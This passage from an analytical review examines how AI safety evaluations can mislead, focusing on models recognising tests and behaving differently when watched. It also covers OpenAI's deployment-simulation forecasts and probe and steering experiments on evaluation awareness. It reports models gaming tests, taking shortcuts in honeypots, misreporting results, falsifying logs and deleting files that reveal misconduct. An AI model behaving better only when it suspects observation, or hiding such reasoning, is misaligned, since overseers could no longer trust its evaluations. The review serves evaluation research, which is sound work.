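Questionnaires can still be useful for comparing models, even if the models behave worse as agents. If three models refused 99%, 95% and 90% of harmful requests in a questionnaire, and 70%, 60% and 50% as agents, the questionnaire would greatly understate the risk but rank the models correctly. A developer deciding whether to release one of them would still need its refusal rate as an agent. To find out whether the ranking holds in practice, researchers would have to test many models both ways, with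 several scaffolds.

The defender could also argue that models know themselves well enough to predict what they would do. Two studies give this some support. In one, models trained on their own past responses predicted those responses better than other models with the same training could. In the other, models trained to write insecure code could describe this tendency without being taught to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept these results but point out that the first study used very simple tasks, such as predicting the second character of an answer. Predicting one's behaviour over hours of work with unfamiliar tools is much harder. Even a model that could do it might give the answer it expects the questioner to like.

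The two authors call their evidence preliminary and accept that a good questionnaire may be valid for risks that arise in conversation. They also suggest a way to justify wider use: train models to have a known bad tendency, run them with different scaffolds, and see whether the questionnaire identifies them. This comes close to the causal test that Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity requires, which psychologists can rarely run on people.

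### Situations, trained characters and memory

Psychologists have found similar results in people. Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that trait scores rarely correlate above about 0.30 with what a person does in a particular situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves cite an experiment in which people's answers to imaginary dilemmas did not predict their choices in a real one. If we still attribute traits to people despite this evidence, it seems unfair to deny that a model has traits because its behaviour depends on the situation.

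Part of the answer to Mischel was that a single action is a poor measure of behaviour. Suppose a trait score correlates at 0.30 with any one action, and any two actions correlate at 0.20 with each other across people. The score's correlation with the average of 20 actions is

0.30 × √(20 / (1 + 19 × 0.20)) ≈ 0.61

Averaging a person's actions over many situations removes much of what is peculiar to each situation and leaves what the actions have in common. Researchers can do this far more easily with models, because they can put each model through hundreds of situations. But averaging only helps if the actions have something in common. If a model's honesty in a chat is unrelated to its honesty in a coding task, an average over both doesn't measure a general tendency to be honest. Averages are also less useful for safety, where one rare action can matter more than a thousand ordinary ones.

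Developers try to make models behave consistently. Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter describes how Anthropic uses a written constitution to generate rewards for its model Claude across a wide range of training situations, hoping to tie more of its behaviour to one well-meaning character. If this works, the assistant character becomes the best candidate for having a trait, and a questionnaire might be a fair way to assess it. Until there is better evidence, the newsletter refers to context-dependent habits rather than traits. That seems sensible, because questionnaires resemble the conversations in which developers train the character. Consistency in long agentic tasks, where nothing in the prompt hints at ethics, would be much stronger evidence than consistent questionnaire answers.

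An agent that keeps notes between tasks acquires a history of its own, so two agents with the same weights can come to behave differently. After a month with a careless team, one may have saved advice to skip tests before a deadline, while another has saved a warning never to do so. Such notes bring back the carryover from earlier tasks that fresh runs remove. An agent that takes a personality test twice may even find its first answers in its notes and copy them, which would produce perfect but uninformative retest agreement.

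It would also make some human methods usable again. A researcher could start 50 agents from the same weights, let each work with a different team for a month, and then test them all twice, deleting any record of the first test before the second. Because the agents would differ, the researcher could calculate an ordinary retest correlation. Swapping two agents' memories would show whether a trait depends on the memories or on the rest of the system.

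Researchers can copy and restore an agent's notes, unlike a person's past, so they can still rerun the agent from the same point. But they cannot skip the month of work that produces the notes. A developer who tests only agents with empty memories learns how they behave on their first day. To find out how they behave later, the developer has to test them again with memories from real use.

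## Comparisons of behaviour in tests and in real use

Even an agent with realistic memories may behave differently if it recognises a test. Psychologists have long had this problem with people. In 1962 Martin Orne described giving volunteers 2,000 sheets each of random digits to add up. After five and a half hours they were still working, and the experimenter gave up. Orne then told people to tear up each sheet they finished, and they still kept going, apparently because they thought the task was a test of endurance. He concluded that people in experiments try to be good subjects and look for cues, known as demand characteristics, about what the researcher expects.

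The Hawthorne effect is the idea that people change their behaviour because they know someone is watching. It is named after a factory near Chicago where, in the 1920s, workers supposedly produced more whenever managers changed the lighting, even when they dimmed it. Steven Levitt and John List reanalysed the surviving records in 2011 and found no such pattern, though they did find weak signs of a subtler effect.

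If observation is what matters, an AI model that recognises a test should usually behave better in it. If Orne's account applies, the model could behave better or worse, depending on what it thinks the test is for.

Orne's volunteers knew little about the experiments they were in, but models learn from text that includes research on AI evaluations. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI, reports a sign of this. In its reasoning during five safety tests, an OpenAI model mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and the model seemed to use its name for almost anything to do with testing.

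Debriefing also works differently for models. Orne asked volunteers after an experiment what they thought it had been about, and a researcher can ask a model the same question at the end of a run. But the model starts a new run with no memory of anything the researcher explained after the last one, so unlike a debriefed person, it can take the same test again.

The biggest advantage of AI evaluations over human-subject experiments is that researchers can run the same model version with and without a cue. Orne had to compare different groups of people or rely on what participants said about their expectations.

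### How often models recognise tests

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT conversations and in existing tests. They used three measures of whether the model recognised that it was being tested. A separate run of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Automated monitors searched the model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone might score or monitor it.

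| Sign of recognition | Real use | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 identifies the transcript as a test when asked | 5.4% | About 100% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Its reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0% |
| Its reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 61.9% to 76.0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

The first row shows only that GPT-5.2 can identify tests when asked. It had the whole transcript, and its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested. The other two rows show what came up without prompting, but they miss anything the model recognised and did not write down. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also compares voiced awareness in tests and real use, warns that its absence is not evidence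 that a model is unaware.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a test that tempts a model to falsify safety logs. Late in one stage of training, 54.9% of runs included metagaming, and the model misbehaved in 95.2% of runs. By the time of release, these figures had fallen to 2.7% and 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to leave its reasoning about the test unwritten.

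Other measures of awareness do not agree with one another much either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) applied six of them to open models and found that the results were barely correlated. For instance, a model could be good at spotting tests without being especially sensitive to safety-related wording. A developer who reports a single awareness rate therefore needs to say which kind of awareness was measured.

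Models can become more aware of being tested without anyone training them for it. During one stage of capabilities training for OpenAI's o3, which included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The trend has continued in newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) as stating that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

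Anthropic reported a similar rise for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from automated safety audits, a judge model found that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped something it did. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The omission is serious because a reader who knows only that awareness is common cannot tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested.

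*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that telling models they were talking to real users only slightly reduced their suspicion of being tested. They still put the probability that they were in a test at between 15% and 55%. Prompts written in the style of an AI researcher raised that probability by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary prompts, whatever the models had been told about their situation. The style of a prompt can therefore be a demand characteristic, and the researcher may not notice it.

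### A test in which models behaved worse

In a study for OpenAI published on 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test called "Respecting Warnings" and in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to the news site Infobae. Most worries about evaluation awareness concern the opposite pattern, in which models behave well only when tested.

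The models also voiced awareness of being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Hsu and Arnesen argue that the models' beliefs about what the test was measuring were decisive. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, compared with 22.8% when they thought the aim was to resist prompt injection and 46.1% overall.

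In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a file. A model that mistakes a warning in a file for a prompt injection may ignore it, as it should ignore a real attack. This is a demand characteristic in Orne's sense, except that the model misread what the experimenter wanted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had pointed out in March that a model can correctly identify an alignment test and still be wrong about which behaviour will earn a reward.

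Wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole gap between test and real use. If every attempt had succeeded as often as those with the correct guess, overall success would have been 61.3% instead of 46.1%. That increase of about 15 points would cover the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. Wrong guesses may have been more common or lowered success more for some models, but the rest of the gap could also come from differences between the cases, which the researchers acknowledge were only approximately matched.

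It is also unclear how much the guess causes the behaviour. Some warnings may look more suspicious than others, and a suspicious warning could lead a model both to think of prompt injection and to ignore the warning. OpenAI says its experiments suggest the guess can help explain the gap. A convincing check would keep each warning the same, change only what the model believes about the purpose of the test, and see whether success changes by a similar amount.

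The real cases are also unusual. Even their lowest rate of voiced awareness, 4.6%, is more than 200 times the 0.018% that Williams and colleagues found in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, products and measures. But it suggests that a real coding task with a warning in it can look like a test, and that these cases are a poor guide to how often models voice this awareness in everyday use.

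According to OpenAI, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. Like a safety questionnaire, the test may therefore rank models correctly even though its rates are far from those in real use. Six models are too few to show that it would rank others correctly.

### Adding one sentence to a test

Hsu and Arnesen compared different situations, so they could not hold everything except the test constant. A small experiment from the same month, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), did hold the task constant. It ran two of Anthropic's models on a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to misbehave, in this case by taking a shortcut. The models did the task with and without the opening line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

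| Model | Runs with a shortcut, without the line | Runs with a shortcut, with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Adding the line to the prompt hardly affected Fable 5.1, but it cut Fable 5.2's shortcuts by 27 points. The research took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative for that reason. Because the tests were expensive to run, the experiment used only the prompt change that had seemed most telling in earlier work. The added line was also very obvious and unlike anything the model would normally see, as peralice notes. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after a reader raised doubts in a comment.

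The 27-point drop does not measure the difference between a test and real use, because Fable 5.2 may have recognised some of the tests without the line. Suppose it did so in half of those runs, and that recognising a test by itself has the same effect as being told. It would then take a shortcut in 7% of the runs where it recognised the test. To produce the overall rate of 34%, the rate in the other runs, b, would have to satisfy

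0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × b = 34%

which gives b = 61%. If the model never recognised the test without the line, b would be 34%. These are very different estimates of how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, and the experiment cannot decide between them.

Besides revealing a test, the line states that the benchmark measures behaviour, which suggests that someone will look for shortcuts and count them against the model. Rerunning the task with a line that instead describes a test of coding speed would show whether recognising a test is enough to produce the same effect. If Orne's account is right, the coding-speed line might even increase the shortcuts.

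Other results from the same author suggest that Fable 5.2's restraint was specific to recognisable honeypots. Across an unfinished set of honeypot tasks, the model cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. Its answers looked so honest at first that peralice suspected the graders of raising false alarms, but Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers its own code used. It also exploited flaws in a coding task that was not a honeypot. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, but is much better at avoiding the specific traps researchers set.

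There is wider evidence that recognising a test usually makes models look safer. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* placed honeypots in four real codebases and gave models goals that conflicted with their task. Awareness of the test typically reduced scheming (covertly pursuing such a goal), though some models still schemed after recognising the test. A post by Bharadwaj describes work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute in which newer open models mentioned tests more often and seemed safer as a result.

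A model can also learn to behave worse when it is tested. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic described a version of Claude they had deliberately trained on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model, like the ordinary version, refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things if the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. Telling this model about a test would therefore make it look more dangerous than it is in ordinary conversation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) adds that a model may also behave badly in a test because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

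These results fit Orne's account better than the simple idea that observation improves behaviour. They also mean that no single correction for evaluation awareness will work for every test, because an adjustment that works for a honeypot would increase the error in Hsu and Arnesen's test.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation avoids many of these cues by starting from real conversations. Suppose the company is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. The method has five steps.

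1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and software removes details that could identify the user.
2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply in place of the one that GPT-5.2 gave.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions counts how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
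5. If the company releases GPT-5.4, the same grading model examines real conversations with it, and the researchers compare the rates with the forecast.

This is the kind of rerun described earlier, in which the context stays the same and the model changes. Because the openings are a random sample of real use, researchers also have to guess less about which situations matter. The conversations may contain failures that no test designer would have thought to look for.

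Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dated from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content that OpenAI prohibits and lies about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts included a software change made after the model's release. For the earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

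OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) expresses forecast errors as a factor, which is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. The median error was a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.67 cases per 100,000 messages when the real rate is 10. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and the real rate was 35.2.

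To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to openings from its own real conversations. Let r(A→B) be the rate at which model A misbehaves when it continues conversations recorded with model B, and r(A) its real rate after release. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate is then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket is the effect of using conversations with an older model. The second is the effect of the simulation, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same and only the technical conditions differ. Most of the largest errors came from the second. Without the simulation effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because the developer can improve its software but cannot know in advance what people will ask the next model.

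### Comparison with simpler forecasts

A forecast is useful only if it improves on what the developer could have predicted without it. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasting method with two simpler ones. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other assumed no change from the previous model.

| Comparison for GPT-5.4 | Deployment Simulation predicted better in |
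|---|---|
| Against Challenging Prompts, for prohibited content | 6 of 9 categories |
| Against assuming no change, for all categories | 11 of 20 |
| Against assuming no change, where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 8 of 11 |

In a test planned in advance, the simulation did not predict GPT-5.4's rates better than the assumption that they would match GPT-5.2's (p = 0.66). That assumption was hard to improve on because many of the rates changed little. The simulation was most useful when rates changed. Across several releases, where both methods applied and a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all categories with a change that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

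A developer does not know in advance which rates will change. A forecast of a large increase may be accurate, or it may be one of the method's occasional large errors. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the results harder to rely on for release decisions.

The replies showed few signs of evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones, and it mentioned alignment tests less often in simulation than in real use. Recorded chats contain few clues that a model is being tested, because the model receives the same text as in the original conversation and the simulation usually ends after its reply.

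A single reply cannot show how a user would react to the new model or how a long conversation would develop, although Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns. The sample also excludes business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. If these users and conversations differ from those in the sample, the forecasts may not apply to them.

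Rare failures are a bigger problem. OpenAI states that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent conversations, when each has a probability p of containing one, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 9.5% chance of producing even one case, but a service with a billion conversations would have about 100. Developers need other methods for such failures. OpenAI uses AI agents that repeatedly change tasks to provoke misbehaviour, and these have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. This method shows that a failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. OpenAI has also replayed past incidents to check whether new safeguards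 would catch them, which works only for failures that someone has already noticed.

### Replaying the work of agents

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the new model will soon do something that the old one did not. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 in Codex.

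The simulating model could see the original record, so that an identical command would get an identical result. It also had a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated endings to the same task and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the simulating model had none of this extra information, and in 49.5% when the simulating model had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

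That result depends on GPT-5.4, which both produced the tool responses and judged them. A more capable model might notice inconsistencies that it missed. In its later account of the method, OpenAI warns that such errors can show a model that it is in a simulation, and that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. The employees' records also came only from tasks where the full state of the code was available. The evidence for agents is therefore weaker than for chat, and developers would have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

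### Real use as a criterion

Employers compare applicants' test scores with their later performance at work, which is a human version of the last step of Deployment Simulation. Medical researchers have sent actors to doctors as unannounced patients, so that the doctors would not realise they were being tested. But no human study could put a new doctor into the middle of thousands of past consultations without the doctor noticing. The patients would have to return with the same symptoms and no memory of the first visit. A chat model's only contact with a user is the text in its context, so a recorded conversation can reproduce the situation almost completely.

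Sampling test situations from real use improves external validity because the situations are ones the model actually meets and give it fewer reasons to suspect a test, but the results can still go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that a typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during the months when one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of that variation, but a forecast based on conversations from a few months earlier can still be wrong. Forecasts based on recent conversations should be more accurate, unless a new product or tool suddenly changes how people use the model.

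Outside researchers can get part of this benefit. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. The method could reveal large differences between models, but an auditor who needs accurate rates still depends on the developer for recent conversations.

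Checking forecasts after release also gives evaluators an outcome outside the test to compare with the score, which they have often lacked. But developers can measure rates of behaviour in real use only for models they release, just as employers validating a hiring test can see the job performance only of people they hire. If a company fixes or withholds a model because of a forecast of bad behaviour, no one learns whether the forecast was right.

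The measure of the outcome also has to be accurate. In Deployment Simulation, the same grading model produces both the forecast and the rate after release. If it overlooks a kind of deception in both, the two figures will agree and both will be too low. For prohibited content, people can check a sample of the grades by reading the replies. Deception is harder to check, because the grader often has to infer a model's intentions from its chain of thought, and the model may not write them down. Agreement between a forecast and later use is therefore least reassuring for the properties that most worried Uuk and colleagues, such as strategic deception.

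## Studies that measure and alter a model's internal activity

A grader that reads only a model's chain of thought will miss anything the model did not write down. Researchers who have the weights can also examine the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes to produce each token. Activations can provide evidence of how a subject arrived at an answer, called response-process evidence, which has always been hard to get from people.

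### Why this evidence is thin for people

Psychologists mostly rely on think-aloud reports, reaction times and brain imaging. Talking while solving a problem may change how a person solves it, and people often don't know what influenced them. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

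Reaction times do not depend on what people say about themselves, but a slow answer can come from careful thought, doubt or a distraction. The most common kind of brain scan tracks blood flow, which lags several seconds behind brain cell activity, and each point in the image averages over a huge number of cells. Researchers can disturb a patch of a person's brain with a magnetic pulse, but they cannot turn down only the belief that an experiment is a test, as they can try to do with a model.

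### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They could build one to investigate whether the model internally distinguishes tests from real use.

1. Collect texts and label each one as a test or as real use.
2. Run the model on every text and save the activations from one of its layers (the stages of calculation between input and output).
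3. Average the activations for each label, subtract the real-use average from the test average, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, v.
4. Score a new text by multiplying its activations, h, by v, number by number, and adding up the results.
5. Check the scores on labelled texts that played no part in the first three steps.

Say a layer has only three activations, which average (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) for tests and (0.3, 0.2, −0.4) for real use. The difference is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which already has length 1. A new text with activations (1, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. The test average scores 0.86 and the real-use average scores −0.14, so the new text looks like a test.

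*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per token passing between them. The researchers measured the probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from real use. It was 0.81 on 120 new texts, compared with 0.5 for guessing and an average of 0.48 for random directions. The 0.81 is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same 120 texts to pick the best layer.

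An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the model's internal activity, but not that it affects the answer. For example, a probe could probably detect that a text is in French even where the language makes no difference to what the model does.

### How steering tests a cause

To find out whether the information matters, researchers can add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

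h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards "test" and a negative one towards "real use". In the example, α = −2 turns (1, 0.5, 0.5) into (−0.2, 0.5, −1.1) and lowers the probe score from 1.0 to −1.0. The model then continues from the altered numbers, and the researchers compare its behaviour with that in an ordinary run. They repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length, because any large disturbance might change what a model does.

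Under Borsboom's causal account of validity, a change in the attribute should change the score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* ran a test close to this on six open models. A judge model rated, from 0 to 3, how clearly each model stated that it was being evaluated. Adding the probe direction to the models' activations raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Without this steering, the judge gave at least 93.9% of outputs a zero, and its ratings rarely matched the probe's scores for the same prompts. A model's statements about being tested can therefore change under strong steering and still be a poor measure of the internal signal in ordinary runs.

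Evaluators hope that a safety score will stay the same when they reduce the model's awareness of being tested, because the score should reflect how the model tends to behave. If the score gets worse, that awareness may have raised the original score.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its awareness turned down

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports this experiment on a commercial model. Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in honeypots but often said they looked like tests. Anthropic wanted to know how much of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the tests.

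Anthropic steered the model away from 14 directions in its activations, one at a time. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many "features". People or another model label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. The labels for these ten included "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four directions came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

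| Test | Runs that mention a test, without steering | Harmful actions, without steering | Highest rate of harmful actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8% to 9% |
| 50 research sabotage tasks | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the honeypots, all 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but only some led to harmful actions. Ten random features reduced these mentions less and produced no harmful actions. This makes it unlikely that just any strong push would have had the same effect. The comparison is less exact for the four prompt-pair directions, because Anthropic matched the strength of the random features only to the other ten directions.

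In one honeypot, the model could delete files that would reveal its own misconduct. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When Anthropic steered it away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour even when the model does not mention it. But the steered model did not reason about whether to delete the files, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have damaged its reasoning.

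Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles, so the finding doesn't show that it was plotting to deceive its testers. The 8% to 9% rate of harmful actions isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the researchers adjusted the strength of the steering by hand to get the largest visible effect without making the output incoherent. Even with this steering, the model did slightly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took harmful actions in about 11% of the honeypots.

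### Separating awareness from refusal

Another explanation, which a comparison with random directions cannot rule out, is that a direction for "this is a test" also contains some of the model's tendency to refuse. Steering away from it would then directly make the model less safe, regardless of any change in its awareness of being tested. Anthropic thought this unlikely because its contrasting prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour, but could not exclude it.

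Feng and colleagues tested the explanation in November 2026 by altering individual neurons, the units whose activity each layer combines into its output. They took 147 sentences from QwQ-32B's chains of thought that raised the possibility that the model was being tested. Only three contained explicit words of refusal. The researchers selected neurons that were unusually active or inactive in these sentences compared with the rest of the same text, then fixed those neurons at their average activity outside the sentences.

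Holding 5,000 neurons at fixed values, about 0.3% of the total, nearly eliminated statements about being tested. Across QwQ-32B, three versions of another open model and several sets of harmful requests, the rate of such statements ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% before the change and was at most 1.4% after it. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect. QwQ-32B still worked after the change, with little drop in its scores on science, mathematics and instruction-following tests.

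QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, and the drop in how often it mentioned tests could not explain this. On questions where it mentioned no test before or after the change, fixing 30,000 neurons cut refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when random neurons were fixed. Either the change had weakened the model's unstated awareness of being tested, or the neurons had been directly increasing refusals.

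To separate these two effects, the researchers found a refusal direction, r, by comparing activations for prompts that the model usually refused with those for prompts it usually answered. If Δ is the change that fixing the neurons makes to a layer's output, and r has a length of 1, they replaced Δ with

Δ − (r · Δ)r

where r · Δ is the amount of the change that lies along r. This leaves the layer's push towards refusal as it was and keeps the rest of the change. With 10,000 neurons, refusals fell from 59.7% to 54.0% under the ordinary method but only to 57.3% when the researchers preserved the refusal component. They divided the 5.7-point drop as follows.

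| Source of the drop in refusals | Percentage points | Share of the drop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing text about being tested | 0.2 | 4% (−6% to 12%) |
| Weaker unspoken awareness and other internal changes | 2.2 | 39% (16% to 62%) |
| Weaker direct push towards refusal | 3.3 | 57% (35% to 83%) |

Attributing the whole drop to reduced awareness would overstate the effect of awareness by more than a factor of two. The 39% is an upper limit for unspoken awareness, because it includes any other internal change that affects refusals. The refusal direction may also be incomplete, in which case some of that 39% belongs in the last row.

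Ordinary steering had the same problem, more obviously. On a set of harmful agent tasks, steering QwQ-32B towards real use cut refusals from 31.0% to 23.1%, but mentions of a test fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%, which could be due to chance. A researcher who looked only at refusals would have taken their drop as strong evidence that awareness makes the model safer. Feng and colleagues ran the refusal analysis on only one model, so the proportions may be quite different for Claude. Anthropic could check by repeating its experiment with the refusal component held constant.

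### Whether different measures agree

These experiments all use the term "evaluation awareness", but some measure it by what a model writes, some by a probe of its internal activity, and some by its behaviour. If the measures have convergent validity, models that score high on one should tend to score high on the others, as people do on test X and an existing anxiety scale in Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary example.

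*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (June 2026) found little correlation between six measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models. The measures included how well a model spots tests among chat transcripts, how well it spots them when tests and real requests come in the same formats, how clearly a probe separates tests from real requests, and how much the model's answers to harmful requests change when the prompt describes the situation differently. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was statistically significant. Spotting tests in transcripts correlated at −0.18 with spotting them when the formats matched, and at −0.11 with the probe's performance.

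These correlations are very low for measures of the same property. With about 35 models, a rough 95% interval around −0.11 runs from −0.43 to 0.23. This includes a weak positive correlation but excludes one as strong as the 0.68 between test X and the existing anxiety scale. The uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests because many of the models are related. For example, the study counts the same Qwen3 weights twice, with and without a reasoning mode.

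The only significant correlation, −0.79, was between how well models spotted tests in transcripts and how much the prompt's description of a harmful request swayed them. The models that were best at recognising tests changed their answers least, even after the researchers controlled for model size. If recognising a test made models change their behaviour, one would expect the opposite.

The study concludes that evaluation awareness is at least three loosely connected things, but the correlations could also be weak because some of the measures are poor. Models with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance on the transcripts, so the differences between their scores are mostly noise, which lowers correlations. The probe measure used each model's best layer, which favors layers that scored well by chance. In one small Llama model, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.86, while the average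 layer had 0.56. Under either explanation, a developer cannot substitute one of these measures for another.

Steering provided evidence of a link between spotting tests and complying with harmful requests, which the correlations across models had missed. The researchers pushed one Llama model along an awareness direction in three layers at once, which reduced its AUROC for spotting tests from 0.68 to 0.55. A random direction changed the AUROC by only 0.01. The awareness direction also changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. The two behaviours share a cause in this model, even if other differences between models hide the link when researchers compare many of them.

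But the effect on harmful requests was the opposite of Anthropic's. Pushing the Llama model towards "real use" made it comply about 7.5 percentage points less often, and pushing it towards "evaluation" made it comply more often by about the same amount. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that reducing a model's awareness of being tested will reveal worse behaviour. Like the behavioural gaps between tests and real use, the direction of the effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

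### Labels that need checking

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained its probes on real chats and prompts from published tests, including school mathematics problems. Such a probe could score well by distinguishing chats from mathematics problems, without detecting anything about being tested. Questionnaires can have the same problem of construct validity, but here it comes from the choice of training examples.

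One way to control for format is to include real requests that look like test questions, and tests that look like casual chat. When the June 2026 study did this, one Gemma model's AUROC for spotting tests fell from 0.68 to 0.51, close to chance. Probes did better, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.75 for ten Gemma models, so they were picking up more than format. However, when the researchers broke one small model's probe direction down into features, those that pointed towards "evaluation" responded to things like digits and capital letters.

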